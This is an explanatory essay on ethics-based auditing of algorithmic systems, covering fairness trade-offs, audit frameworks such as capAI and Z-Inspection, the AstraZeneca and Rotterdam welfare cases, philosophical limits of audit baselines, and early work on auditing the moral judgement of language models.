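*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the conflict between fairness measures seems inescapable only because people focus on the moment of decision. Green recommends also looking at what happens before and after it. A government can reduce the inequalities that give groups different base rates, for example by improving access to education and housing. It can also make an unfavourable decision less harmful. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking to jail people accused of minor or non-violent offences before trial, and Green reports that they saw no increase in reoffending.

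Green's argument does not refute the theorems. The measures will still conflict as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, but a policy change can make the conflict matter less. Base rates may also change in response to the decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that when people adjust their behaviour to a classifier, equal error rates and equal predictive values can be achieved together.

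In Amsterdam, a flag could have led to a phone call about a missing document while payments continued. A wrongly flagged applicant would then have lost a few minutes instead of facing a home visit and a late payment. The city could not have made every such change on its own because, according to a spokesperson, the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish".

De Zwart suggested using prediction instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, probably at different rates for different groups. But a false positive would mean only an unnecessary letter, while a false negative could leave someone without money they were owed. An auditor of that system would have good reason to look first at the false negative rate, which Amsterdam's chosen measure did not include.

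## How is an ethics-based audit carried out?

In an ethics-based audit, the auditor turns a principle such as autonomy into questions that can be answered with evidence, gathers that evidence, and reports how closely a system or organisation follows the principle. There is no agreed standard method, but Mökander and colleagues reviewed the existing frameworks and found that most follow roughly the same steps. The organisation describes the system's purpose, sets the criteria for judging it, and discloses what data it uses and who is involved. It assesses the effects on people and the environment, and decides whether the benefits justify using the system despite the remaining risks. It also checks that the system is reliable, safe and transparent, documents the results, and repeats the process periodically.

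According to Mökander and colleagues, managers are responsible for making a system ethically sound. The auditor verifies their claims about it and makes sure there is enough documentation to answer questions from public authorities or decision subjects. The auditor does not have to decide whether the benefits justify the use.

### From a principle to a finding

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency when they arrive, and wants to know whether the software respects their autonomy.

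The managers and the auditor first agree on the scope. They might include the software, the nurses who use it and the information that patients receive, but leave out the ambulance service. They then write an audit plan that states the scope and lists the people the auditor may interview and the records the auditor may see.

The managers then choose the principles. More than 75 organisations had published AI ethics guidelines by 2019, and these broadly converge on five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which means being both understandable and accountable. "Autonomy" is too vague to test, so the hospital could promise that patients will know about the software, can correct information about themselves, and can ask a nurse to reassess them. It cannot let patients choose their own place in the queue, because someone else may need care more urgently.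 The written promises become the baseline, and the auditor looks for evidence of whether the hospital keeps each one.

| Promise | Evidence | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients know that software helps to rank them | Interviews with 50 patients in the waiting room | 32 of the 40 fluent English speakers knew, but only 1 of the other 10 |
| Patients can correct information about themselves | A test with 20 errors planted in dummy records | Staff corrected all 20 on request |
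| Patients can ask a nurse to reassess them | The log of 60 requests made in one month | A nurse reassessed 54 of the patients within 15 minutes |

The auditor would report that staff correct records reliably and usually reassess patients who ask. But patients who speak little English rarely know about the software, so they are unlikely to ask. The auditor could not have learned this from the log alone, because it lists only patients who made a request.

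The obvious remedy is for nurses to explain the software to each patient. At one minute each, 180 patients a day would take three hours of nurses' time, and seriously ill people would wait longer. The auditor can describe this conflict between autonomy and avoiding harm and estimate the drawbacks of each option, but the managers have to choose. Mökander and colleagues want them to reach a solution that is at least "publicly defensible". The managers might choose translated notices and a prompt on the nurse's screen whenever a patient needs an interpreter. They would record this in an action plan with a deadline and the name of the person responsible, and the auditor would repeat the interviews six months later.

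The result depends on how the promises are worded, as with AI developers' own safety frameworks. If the hospital had promised only to display a notice, the auditor would have found nothing wrong.

### Functionality, code and impact

Auditors can gather evidence about the software in three ways. In a functionality audit, they examine the reasons behind its decisions, such as why the hospital ranks patients by their predicted need for intensive care. In a code audit, they read the source code, and might discover that the software ignores what patients say about their pain. In an impact audit, they study the software's effects on people, including how common and severe they are. Mökander and colleagues recommend combining all three. An auditor who read only the code would have missed the language problem, because it lay in what the hospital told its patients.

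Software tools can help with part of this work. Microsoft's Fairlearn lets an auditor compare how different models perform, and a method called SHAP estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. But an auditor using SHAP may not notice that one of them is a proxy for a patient's ethnicity.

Mökander and colleagues also propose seven criteria for a good procedure. The examples in the table apply them to the hospital.

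| Criterion | What it requires | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Treat the system as part of its social setting | Examine the notices and the nurses' workload as well as the software |
| Traceable | Assign responsibilities and document decisions | Record who approved an English-only notice |
| Accountable | Link unethical behaviour to proportionate sanctions | Hold a manager to account for ignoring a finding |
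| Strategic | Align values with policies and incentives | Stop rewarding the department for short waits alone |
| Dialectic | Treat the audit as a constructive collaboration | Let nurses challenge the auditor's questions and suggest better ones |
| Continuous | Monitor the system's effects over time | Repeat the patient interviews |
| Driving re-design | Use the findings to change the system | Add the interpreter prompt to the nurse's screen |

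The researchers drew these criteria from 122 articles and reports and from early attempts at auditing. They did not compare audits that met the criteria with audits that did not. They call the criteria aspirational and doubt that anyone will satisfy them all at once.

Collaboration may also make an auditor too lenient. Mökander and colleagues suggest revoking the licences of both the auditor and the system's owner when a system fails, but this requires a licensing scheme.

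### The AstraZeneca audit

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, which has more than 76,000 employees, let researchers watch it prepare for and undergo an ethics-based audit. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes what they learned over 12 months by joining meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctoral research through a studentship that the University of Oxford administered.

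The baseline for the audit was a set of principles that AstraZeneca's board had published in November 2020. The company's data and AI systems were to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A compliance document translated each principle into more specific commitments. Under fairness, for example, the company said it would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets".

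AstraZeneca's audit took place in the last quarter of 2021. The company's internal audit department coordinated it, and an outside professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name, conducted it. It lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors examined the company's structures and processes for governing AI, then looked more closely at selected projects that developed or used AI. They interviewed key decision-makers and read samples of documentation. They preferred open questions to a yes-or-no checklist. For instance, they asked staff what evidence could show that a system was fair.

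The auditors did not test any individual AI system. Some employees were surprised that they did not review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI." For example, AstraZeneca uses language-processing software to prioritise reports of side effects. By interviewing staff and reading documents, an auditor could establish that a team had a sound procedure for testing such software, but not how many serious reports the software ranked too low.

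Mökander and Floridi defend this approach because it requires less access to confidential data and can improve systems that the company hasn't built yet. They accept that such an audit cannot verify claims about a self-learning system's effects over time.

Their article focuses on what made the AstraZeneca audit difficult, and most of the difficulties concerned management more than technology. It does not give the auditors' verdict on how well the company kept to its principles.

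One difficulty was defining the scope. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad definition of AI would add bureaucracy to well-established work, and one manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. AstraZeneca responded by listing examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. The examples helped staff classify their own projects but did not produce an inventory of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to choose which projects to examine closely, so a team could have hidden a troublesome one.

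Staff in different parts of the company also meant different things by "risk". Research staff thought of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Staff in some parts of AstraZeneca had still not heard of the compliance document when the audit took place, although the company had spent more than six months writing the principles and another year spreading them.

The auditors had a more serious problem with systems bought from suppliers. They asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data, but neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca had full access to this information for the purchased systems. One employee had asked a partner for the data and not received it. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions, partly because a company could otherwise avoid its own principles by outsourcing its riskiest projects.

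### capAI, Z-Inspection and Impact-AI

Other procedures differ in whom the auditors question and what the auditors produce. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) has the most detailed checklist of the three discussed here. It is meant to help providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity with the EU AI Act, though other companies can use it voluntarily. Version 1.0 was written for the draft Act, so a provider would now have to check it against the final text.

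*capAI* has 40 items covering a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The project manager answers 15 of them, the product owner 12, the senior manager responsible for AI seven and the data scientist six. Most items concern sound engineering and record-keeping, such as documenting the training data or testing the model on extreme values. Only two, an "ethical assessment" during design and a schedule of later reviews, directly require checking the system against the company's ethical values.

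The company ends up with three documents. The internal review protocol contains all the answers and normally stays confidential. A summary datasheet goes to the EU's database of high-risk systems, and an optional public scorecard covers the system's purpose, values, data and governance. A patient could learn from the scorecard which values the company professes and where to complain, but not how the company settled a conflict between those values.

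Z-Inspection, which Zicari and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies more on discussion. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes its three phases as "set up", "assess" and "resolve". Organisers first assemble specialists from several fields and agree on a framework. The specialists then write "socio-technical scenarios", which describe how people would use the system in practice. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a team applied Z-Inspection to a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores. The scenarios covered the tool's aim, the people involved, their expectations and how they would interact.

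The specialists compare claims about the system with the evidence and link each problem to an ethical principle. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), they draw on seven requirements from an EU expert group, including safety, transparency and the well-being of society. Finally, they recommend how to deal with the problems.

For the hospital, a team might imagine a woman with chest pain who arrives at night and speaks little English. A nurse, a lawyer and a data scientist discussing her case could identify the language problem before anyone interviewed a patient. They would still need interviews to find out how common the problem was.

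*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) praises Z-Inspection for exposing ethical tensions that "formal tick box compliance" can hide. It also says the process has brought health care systems closer to ethical principles and increased trust among the people involved. Its evidence for the second claim is a 2022 paper by Zicari and colleagues, who developed the process.

The Impact-AI method, which the Alexander von Humboldt Institute presents in *Impact Matters!*, is for outsiders examining a system already in use. Auditors judge the system against sustainability and the public interest. The method's developers worked with Greenpeace and another campaigning organisation. The auditors first read documents and consult independent experts. They then hold at least four interviews, two with the project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead, using a guide with 218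 questions. They ask why the project uses AI at all, whether the people affected helped to design it, what harm it might do and how much energy it consumes.

After analysing the transcripts, the auditors rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red that the public can easily understand. They do not issue a label or check legal compliance. Much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in making the project look good, since the auditors interview users and affected people only when they think it necessary. Two auditors might also choose different colours for the same answer. The institute plans to reduce this risk by describing the best and worst case for each criterion. It also hopes to add experiments on models and data. When it submitted the paper, it had completed two audits and planned to apply the method to 15 projects.

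| | capAI | Z-Inspection | Impact-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The EU AI Act and the company's own values | Mainly the EU expert group's requirements | Sustainability and the public interest |
| Who does the work | Four people inside the company | A mixed team of specialists | Outside researchers, campaigners or public bodies |
| Main evidence | Internal documents and test results | Scenarios, claims and supporting evidence | Interviews and documents |
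| Result | A protocol, a datasheet and an optional scorecard | A list of ethical issues with recommendations | Colour ratings on 32 criteria |
| A question about the triage software | Did the project manager assess it against the company's values? | What happens to a patient who cannot explain her symptoms? | Why use software here, and did patients help to design it? |

### What auditors do in practice

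Professional auditors often examine much less. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people who conduct or coordinate AI ethics audits. The interviewees worked for 23 organisations in seven countries, and 18 of those organisations audited other companies. The researchers found that the audits have the same planning, performing and reporting stages as a financial audit.

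During planning, auditors and clients negotiate the scope. Some auditors examine how a company governs its AI, while others examine only particular algorithms. An audit can last from a few weeks to more than a year. After planning, the auditors mostly identify risks and test models, and almost all of them write a technical report.

The audits focused on bias, privacy and explainability. An auditor might therefore never have raised the hospital's question about autonomy, or might have reduced it to whether the software's rankings could be explained. The auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance staff, and only a few sought out members of the public. At the hospital, this would have meant interviewing the software team but not the patients.

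Clients' motives partly explain this narrow focus. Most auditors said companies wanted to prepare for regulation, and the next most common motive was protecting their reputation. Poor records also hindered audits, because some companies could not locate the data behind their models. One auditor described clients as "nowhere near ready" for an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) also reports that independent auditors struggle to get access to data, although their evaluations tend to be better than those of internal teams.

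Many of the interviewees had no specific measure of success, and some had never thought about one. Others judged success by a smaller gap between groups, a finished report or a client adopting their recommendations. One internal auditor had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or unfair, but gave up after reading more about the subject.

Independence was also weak, because several auditors built models for their clients to improve accuracy or reduce bias and could have been judging their own work at the next audit. Many interviewees acknowledged that they might not be doing "true" auditing. Schiff and colleagues see this as a stage in the profession's development, and credit auditors with interpreting vague rules and persuading companies to keep better records. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before New York's law took effect and the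 EU adopted the AI Act, so some practices may have changed. The sample also came from the private sector, and about two-thirds of the people the researchers approached did not take part.

Almost all the reports were for the client's internal use. If the hospital's auditor had followed this practice, the patients who did not know about the software would not have heard about the finding either.

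## Does an ethics-based audit judge what is right, or only agreement with chosen principles?

An ethics-based audit shows how far a system agrees with the principles someone chose for it. It does not show that those principles are right, so it cannot by itself show that the system is right. The researchers who developed ethics-based auditing largely accept this. It is less clear how much this limit matters and whether some other procedure could judge the principles too.

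Suppose a town council runs a lawful scheme to protect its 2,000 residents over 75 who live alone. Software reads their water meters and raises an alert when someone who normally uses water every day uses none for 24 hours, and the council sends a visitor. The council told all the residents about the scheme by letter and let them opt out, which nobody did, but it never asked for their consent. In one year, visitors answered 300 alerts and found 30 people who had fallen or become seriously ill.

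Two auditors examine the scheme. One uses principles of care, which require preventing serious harm where the burden on others is small and reaching people who cannot ask for help. The other uses principles of self-determination, under which people may be monitored at home only if they have agreed beforehand, and silence never counts as agreement. The scheme passes the first audit and fails the second. If the council asked for permission first, perhaps 1,200 residents would agree, including only 12 of the 30 people in trouble, and the scheme would then fail the first audit and pass the second.

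| | Principles of care | Principles of self-determination |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor everyone who has not opted out | Pass: visitors reach all 30 people | Fail: no resident agreed beforehand |
| Monitor only those who agree | Fail: visitors miss 18 of the 30 | Pass: every monitored resident agreed |

Neither auditor has made a mistake, and they can agree on every figure. Both reports are true, because the original scheme satisfies one set of principles and violates the other. They could not both be true if one meant that the scheme was right and the other that it was wrong. Each report therefore shows only whether the scheme meets the principles its auditor used.

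### The baseline argument

The general argument has five steps.

1. Every audit needs a baseline fixed in advance.
2. The auditor's verdict states how the system relates to that baseline.
3. A baseline can be mistaken or self-serving, and a system can satisfy it all the same.
4. A favourable verdict alone therefore never shows that the system is right.
5. An auditor can also audit the baseline, but only by comparing it with another baseline, and the same problem returns.

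The first step follows from the definition of an audit, but it also has a practical reason. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, observed in 2022 that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance. If the council asked an experienced ethicist to examine its scheme without a fixed standard, it might get a wise answer, but a second ethicist could not check that answer by comparing the scheme with the same standard.

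A favourable verdict can mislead if the chosen principles are too narrow. If the council's only principle were to tell residents how it uses their data, it could do almost anything with the data and still pass. An unfavourable verdict can also mislead. The Somali teachers who shared SIM cards broke a rule, but this did not show that they had done wrong.

The fourth step allows a verdict to support a moral conclusion when it is combined with reasons from outside the audit. If a reader has good reasons to believe that any scheme meeting the principles of care is right, the first auditor's report would complete the case that this scheme is right. The reader's reasons for that belief would not have come from the audit.

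The fifth step starts a regress. An auditor might check the council's principles against a set of European guidelines, and those guidelines against a list of fundamental rights. Someone can still ask why these rights matter, or why one takes priority over another. The checking must go on forever, return to a principle already used, or stop at one that nobody has audited. All justification faces this problem, including in science, so the regress does not prove that nobody can tell right from wrong. But to be entitled to stop at a particular principle, people need a reason that the audit has not given them.

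### How far the founders accept the argument

Mökander and colleagues leave the choice between ethical theories outside the scope of their work. They think it would be naive to suppose that people must settle disputes in moral and political philosophy before designing automated systems. Their procedure therefore works with any predefined set of "coherent and justifiable" principles, which an organisation may borrow or write itself. They do not claim that the procedure codifies ethics, shows managers how to act on its findings or is good in itself. Whichever definition of fairness an organisation picks, they say, the most important thing for the audit is that the organisation publicly states and justifies it.

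This amounts to accepting the first four steps. On this view, an audit is valuable mainly because it reveals which choices an organisation has made and gets people to discuss them. However, someone has to decide whether a set of principles is "justifiable", and an auditor who takes the principles as given has not done so.

Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing. Future research may ease the technical ones, but four are "conceptual", meaning they are logical limits that people will always have to manage.

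- People do not agree on high-level principles. Published guidelines can hide this, because two organisations may both endorse "justice" and mean different things by it.
- Values conflict. A public service can use personal data to suit people's needs better, but they lose some privacy.
- Indirect effects are hard to quantify. A neighbour who used to knock every morning might stop once the council watches the water meter, and no log would record the lost visits.
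- Simple explanations lose information. The Somali payment log recorded that teachers shared SIM cards but not why.

The first two constraints concern the choice of baseline. Mökander and Floridi call the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness "a fundamentally political question". The other two constraints mean that an auditor can misjudge a system even when applying the organisation's own principles.

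Mökander and colleagues warn that automated systems can influence people's preferences, and so change the norms that auditors later measure those systems against. After ten years of water-meter alerts, residents might find it normal for the council to monitor them at home. An auditor who based the principles on what they considered acceptable would then approve a scheme that had helped to shape what residents think.

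### Ethics shopping

An organisation that chooses its own baseline may be tempted by what Mökander and colleagues call "ethics shopping", which means mixing and matching principles from different sources to justify something it already does. The council's scheme would pass if the council took "doing good" from one set of guidelines and "transparency" from another, and left out every principle that mentions consent.

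They distinguish ethics shopping from "ethics bluewashing", in which an organisation makes unsubstantiated claims to appear more ethical than it is. An audit works well against bluewashing because the auditor can discover that the claims are false, but it works less well against shopping, where the claims may all be true. If the council says truthfully that it follows its two principles, the auditor will confirm it.

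Mökander and colleagues argue that audits may still discourage shopping for principles, because an organisation has to state its principles clearly and publish them, which exposes them to criticism. This depends on someone outside the organisation reading them. An auditor could help by comparing the council's list with a widely used one and reporting what is missing, or by recording whether the council wrote its principles before or after it built the system. Missing principles, or principles written after the system was built, would be good reasons for suspicion, but they would not settle whether the council's principles were wrong, since a council can adopt a sound principle late and for bad motives.

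### From "is" to "ought"

The baseline argument resembles one that the Scottish philosopher David Hume made in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that other writers on morality began with claims about what *is* the case and then moved, without explanation, to claims about what *ought* to be. He thought that an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so a writer who introduces one should give a reason for it.

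The second auditor's report contains the same move if someone treats it as a moral judgement:

1. The council monitored 2,000 people at home without their prior agreement.
2. A council ought not to monitor people at home without their prior agreement.
3. The council ought to change its scheme.

The auditor can establish the first statement from letters and meter records. The second is the baseline, and without it the conclusion does not follow, however many facts about the scheme the auditor adds. If the first statement were about the 30 rescues and the second were a principle of care, the same kind of reasoning would lead to the conclusion that the council ought to carry on.

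Hume himself went further and asked readers to examine a wilful murder and find the fact that they call "vice". He wrote that they would find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts until they looked inside themselves and noticed a feeling of disapproval. Many philosophers disagree and believe that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone feels.

The argument about audits holds whether or not moral facts exist. Gabriel (2020) argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that, either way, developers trying to build AI that acts on human values would in practice have to align it with people's beliefs about value, not with value itself. An audit baseline also records what somebody believes. If there is a moral truth about monitoring older people, the council's principles may or may not capture it, and the auditor's comparison will look the same in both cases.

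### Why reasonable people choose different baselines

The American philosopher John Rawls doubted that people would agree on a baseline even if they knew enough and thought carefully. His *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) describes "the fact of reasonable pluralism" as a basic feature of democracy. By this he meant that people normally hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, many of which are reasonable. Rawls called the reasons such disagreement persists the "burdens of judgment", according to *Burdens of judgment*, an entry in a Cambridge reference work on him. They include complicated evidence, vague concepts and differences in life experience. A nurse who has found patients dead on the kitchen floor may favour the water-meter scheme and someone who grew up under a secret police may be horrified by it, without either being ignorant or selfish.

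One of them may be right, so their disagreement doesn't prove that every answer is equally good. But an auditor who sided with the nurse could not expect to convince everyone else who had thought about it honestly.

Gabriel argues that the task for AI is to find a fair way to choose principles when people disagree about morality, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Every leading theory in Western philosophy either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some situations or leaves too much undecided, so it is unlikely that any of them contains the whole truth. Even if someone did find the true theory, evidence and reasoning would probably not persuade everyone else. Building it into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who disagreed, and could lead to domination.

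He is writing about how AI should behave, not how to audit it. But a council that picks the baseline for a scheme affecting 2,000 people faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Is a conditional verdict enough?

A defender of ethics-based auditing can reply that a conditional verdict is still useful. A resident who cares about consent learns from the second report that the council never asked residents for it. A councillor who believed that residents had agreed has to reconsider. Mökander and colleagues call this a diagnostic function, because people need to know what a system is doing before they can ask whether it is ethical.

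This is correct, and it is consistent with the baseline argument. An unfavourable conditional verdict can even support a firm conclusion. Nearly everyone would agree that the scheme is unacceptable if visitors ignore half of the alerts, so an auditor who finds this has given them sufficient reason to condemn it. Finding that visitors answer every alert would remove only that objection. With a baseline of minimum conditions, an auditor can therefore help to show that a system is wrong much more easily than that it is right.

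People misreport the audit when they shorten "the scheme satisfies the council's principles" to "the scheme is ethical", for example on a leaflet, because the auditor has checked only the first claim.

### Courts and ethics committees start from norms too

Judges apply laws they did not write, and research ethics committees start from existing rules on consent and risk. If they can still exercise moral judgement, perhaps an auditor can too.

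Applying a norm can take judgement. Suppose the council promised to "inform" residents, and its letter mentioned the water meters in small print on the third page. The auditor has to decide whether that counts as informing them, and will probably think about why people deserve to know. The second step of the argument therefore needs qualifying, because a verdict concerns the baseline as the auditor interprets it, and the interpretation may involve a good deal of ethics. But finding that the council met the baseline does not show that it acted well, just as a judge's finding that someone acted lawfully does not show that they acted well.

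Courts, unlike most auditors, can also test a rule against a higher one and set it aside. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court had the authority to apply the convention without proving that it was morally correct, but it had to publish its reasons and face a possible appeal. A consultancy that audits a paying client has no comparable authority over the client's principles.

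Even courts leave many of these questions open. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) examine three principles of Dutch administrative law, which require public bodies to give reasons, take due care and act without bias. None of them settles whether a city may use the number of children someone has to calculate a risk score. Cases about algorithms seldom reach the courts, and when one does, the judge considers the algorithm only as part of deciding whether the government acted lawfully.

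### Can an auditor test the principles?

Mökander and colleagues require principles to be coherent and justifiable, so an auditor might begin by testing them for both.

The easier test is whether the principles are coherent. If the council promised to monitor every vulnerable resident and also to monitor nobody without consent, it would break one promise as soon as a vulnerable resident refused. An auditor could point this out without taking sides. But the principles of care, the principles of self-determination, and the principle of always doing whatever costs the council least are each coherent, so this test can't show which are right.

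An auditor can test part of a justification. The council might defend its opt-out scheme by claiming that the most isolated residents never answer letters. The auditor could check this by visiting some of them, and if the claim were false, the defence would fail. If the claim is true, someone still has to decide whether it justifies the scheme. Under the opt-out scheme, visitors reach 18 more people in trouble, and the council monitors 800 people who would not have agreed. To say that reaching the 18 outweighs monitoring the 800, the auditor needs a standard for weighing them, which is another baseline.

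Philosophers have a less rigid method, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person compares general principles with firm judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less convincing until they fit together. Someone who believes in strict consent might imagine a woman lying on her bathroom floor for three days and decide to allow an exception for emergencies. This can improve a set of principles, but it means changing the baseline while examining the case. An auditor has to keep the baseline fixed so that other people can check the result, and this prevents the audit from judging whether the baseline itself is right.

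### Practices that no reasonable principles allow

Some conduct fails by any standard a decent person might propose. If the council sold its alerts to salespeople who prey on confused customers, the auditors could condemn it without agreeing on a moral theory. Rawls (1989) argued in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* that people with divergent moral views can still agree on a political conception of justice. Gabriel applies this idea to AI. People with different religious or philosophical reasons could endorse the same principles for a technology.

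When a system fails an audit against such shared principles, the verdict comes close to an unconditional judgement. But "reasonable" itself has moral content. Rawls counted a doctrine as unreasonable if it violated reciprocity, which roughly means offering other people terms they could accept as free and equal citizens. So a moral requirement, rather than a fact an auditor discovered, excludes the dishonest salesperson's principles. This seems an acceptable place to stop the regress, since few people would want to defend the salesperson.

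A more serious difficulty is that shared principles rule out very little. They would probably allow both versions of the water-meter scheme, and the council would still have to choose between them. People within one society can also agree on something that is wrong. Gabriel warns that an oppressive practice may have widespread support, and that developers may need to build in constraints against it anyway.

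### Can fair deliberation settle the choice?

Even if nobody can prove which principles are correct, people might still choose them fairly. Someone who loses a vote can accept the result as binding and still think it mistaken. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) takes this approach to AI, concluding that people need to agree on principles collectively if some are not to impose their views on others. If residents, nurses and councillors heard the case for both versions of the scheme and chose one, their choice would have an authority that a decision by the software team would lack.

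It could still be wrong, because participants may be misinformed or may have learned to expect too little. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities can become reconciled to deprivation. A lonely resident might welcome the water-meter scheme because it is the only attention the council has ever given her.

The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit has tried deliberation on a real system. It convenes "normative advice commissions" to judge the ethics of particular algorithms. One commission considered software that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The software used more than 60 characteristics of each person. According to Lighthouse Reports, some of the people it flagged only had to show documents, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted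 toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

The commission had five members: a researcher at Rotterdam's ombudsman, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, an alderman from Tilburg, and two academics. They met in June 2023, after the foundation had researched the case and consulted people with experience of re-examination. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out their conclusions. The foundation presented these to the Dutch digitalisation minister in November 2023 (Leiden University, *Algoprudence*, 2023).

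The members concluded that a city may use algorithmic profiling for this purpose, but only under strict conditions. They accepted six of the 17 characteristics they considered and rejected the rest.

| Characteristic | Verdict | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments with the city | Accept | They can reasonably indicate that someone is not cooperating |
| Age | Accept | People cannot change it, but cities already have reason to exempt those above pension age |
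| Postcode | Reject | It can stand in for ethnic origin |
| Low literacy | Reject | It can stand in for origin, although it may also predict honest mistakes |
| Assertiveness, as judged by an official | Reject | Nobody can measure it objectively |
| Work experience by sector | Reject | The job market changes, so last year's pattern may not hold |

They considered excluding every characteristic that people cannot change, but found that this rule did not work. It would have excluded age, which they thought a city could sometimes use with good reason. It might also have allowed postcode, because people can in principle move house, though many poor people have little choice about where they live. They therefore weighed each characteristic separately, which is much closer to reflective equilibrium than to an audit.

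The commission's judgement also depended on the purpose of the re-examination. It rejected low literacy as a criterion for selecting people because it assumed that re-examination would remain a strict and stressful check. If the city wanted to help people correct their paperwork instead, it might have good reason to look for those who struggle to read.

Finally, it rejected the type of model Rotterdam had used, which combined hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The city could have told a resident only that some share of the trees had selected her because of her age, and another share because of her living arrangements. The members thought nobody could meaningfully contest such an explanation. They wanted cities to be able to name an age range and a type of household instead. They also wanted cities to select some people at random so that officials could keep checking the profiles for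 bias.

The commission reached a reasoned ethical judgement, so people can do more than compare a system with a fixed list. The judgement's authority is harder to establish, because Rotterdam had not asked for the advice, the advice was not binding, and none of the five members took part as a welfare recipient. Meuwese and colleagues, who all hold positions at Algorithm Audit, compare such judgements to case law and call them "algoprudence". They want a growing collection of published, reasoned decisions that other organisations can consult and criticise, but they leave open who may act as judge.

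A second commission might deliberate just as carefully and reject age because people cannot choose when they were born, and neither commission would have shown the other to be wrong.

Meuwese and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that other municipalities already draw on the Rotterdam advice. If one of them adopted the list of 17 characteristics as its baseline, an auditor could accurately report that the municipality used age and left out postcode. A 60-year-old selected partly because of her age could still ask why the list allowed the city to use age.

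## Can the moral judgement of an AI model be audited?

An auditor can test parts of an AI model's moral judgement, such as whether it identifies the relevant facts, gives consistent advice and follows its developer's published rules. No test yet shows that the advice is right, and researchers disagree about how well current models perform even on the parts that can be tested.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it a practical question whether moral judgement can be audited. Amsterdam's Smart Check had one task and produced a score, whereas a language model will respond to almost any question, including ones its developer never foresaw, and can give reasons for its answer.

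Suppose a charity runs an advice chatbot for people who care for elderly relatives. A woman asks whether she may open her father's letters because she suspects someone is defrauding him. No later record, such as a hospital admission, will show whether the chatbot's answer was correct, so an error rate is of little use. The auditor has to examine the chatbot's judgement, including whether it considered the father's privacy and asked what he had agreed to.

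### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, proposes auditing at three layers. Older methods assume that a system has a known purpose, but the developer of a language model cannot predict every product that other companies will build with it. The table applies the scheme to the charity's chatbot.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | What the auditor might find | What could stay hidden |
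|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and records | Nobody is responsible for testing personal advice | How the model handles a new kind of question |
| Model | The model's abilities and limits, before anyone builds products with it | Its advice changes when a user rephrases a question | Whether its advice suits carers |
| Application | One product's purpose and its effects over time | Carers in violent families get the same advice as everyone else | A family quarrel that happens weeks later |

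Governance auditors need the most access, including to staff, internal documents and training data. Model auditors need the same access to the model as its developer has. Application auditors can often manage with the product's inputs and outputs. Findings from each layer inform the others. For example, if a model auditor finds that a model is unreliable on legal questions, an application auditor can check whether the charity has allowed for this.

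The scheme's examples of what to test at the model layer are performance, robustness, truthfulness and how well the model protects its training data. Even results on these tests do not carry over easily to particular products. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a model that does well on it may still give false answers in a specialised field. Mökander and his co-authors say that model audits do not aim to ensure that a model is ethical "in any global sense". What counts as unjust discrimination, for instance, depends on the context and the jurisdiction.

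Moral judgement is not one of their examples, but auditors may add any characteristic that is ethically relevant, affects the products built with the model, and can be measured with the available tools. Much of the research since then has been about whether moral judgement can be measured.

### Scoring the answer

The simplest way to audit a model's moral judgement is to give it dilemmas and record its choices. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* presented models with accidents in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people, and compared their choices with those of humans. It measured how strongly each characteristic of the groups affected which one was spared, with 0 meaning no effect. Whether people were obeying the law scored 0.8 for most models in the GPT-4o family and 0.4 for humans. This shows that these models gave more weight to obeying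 the law than humans did, but it doesn't show whose choices were right.

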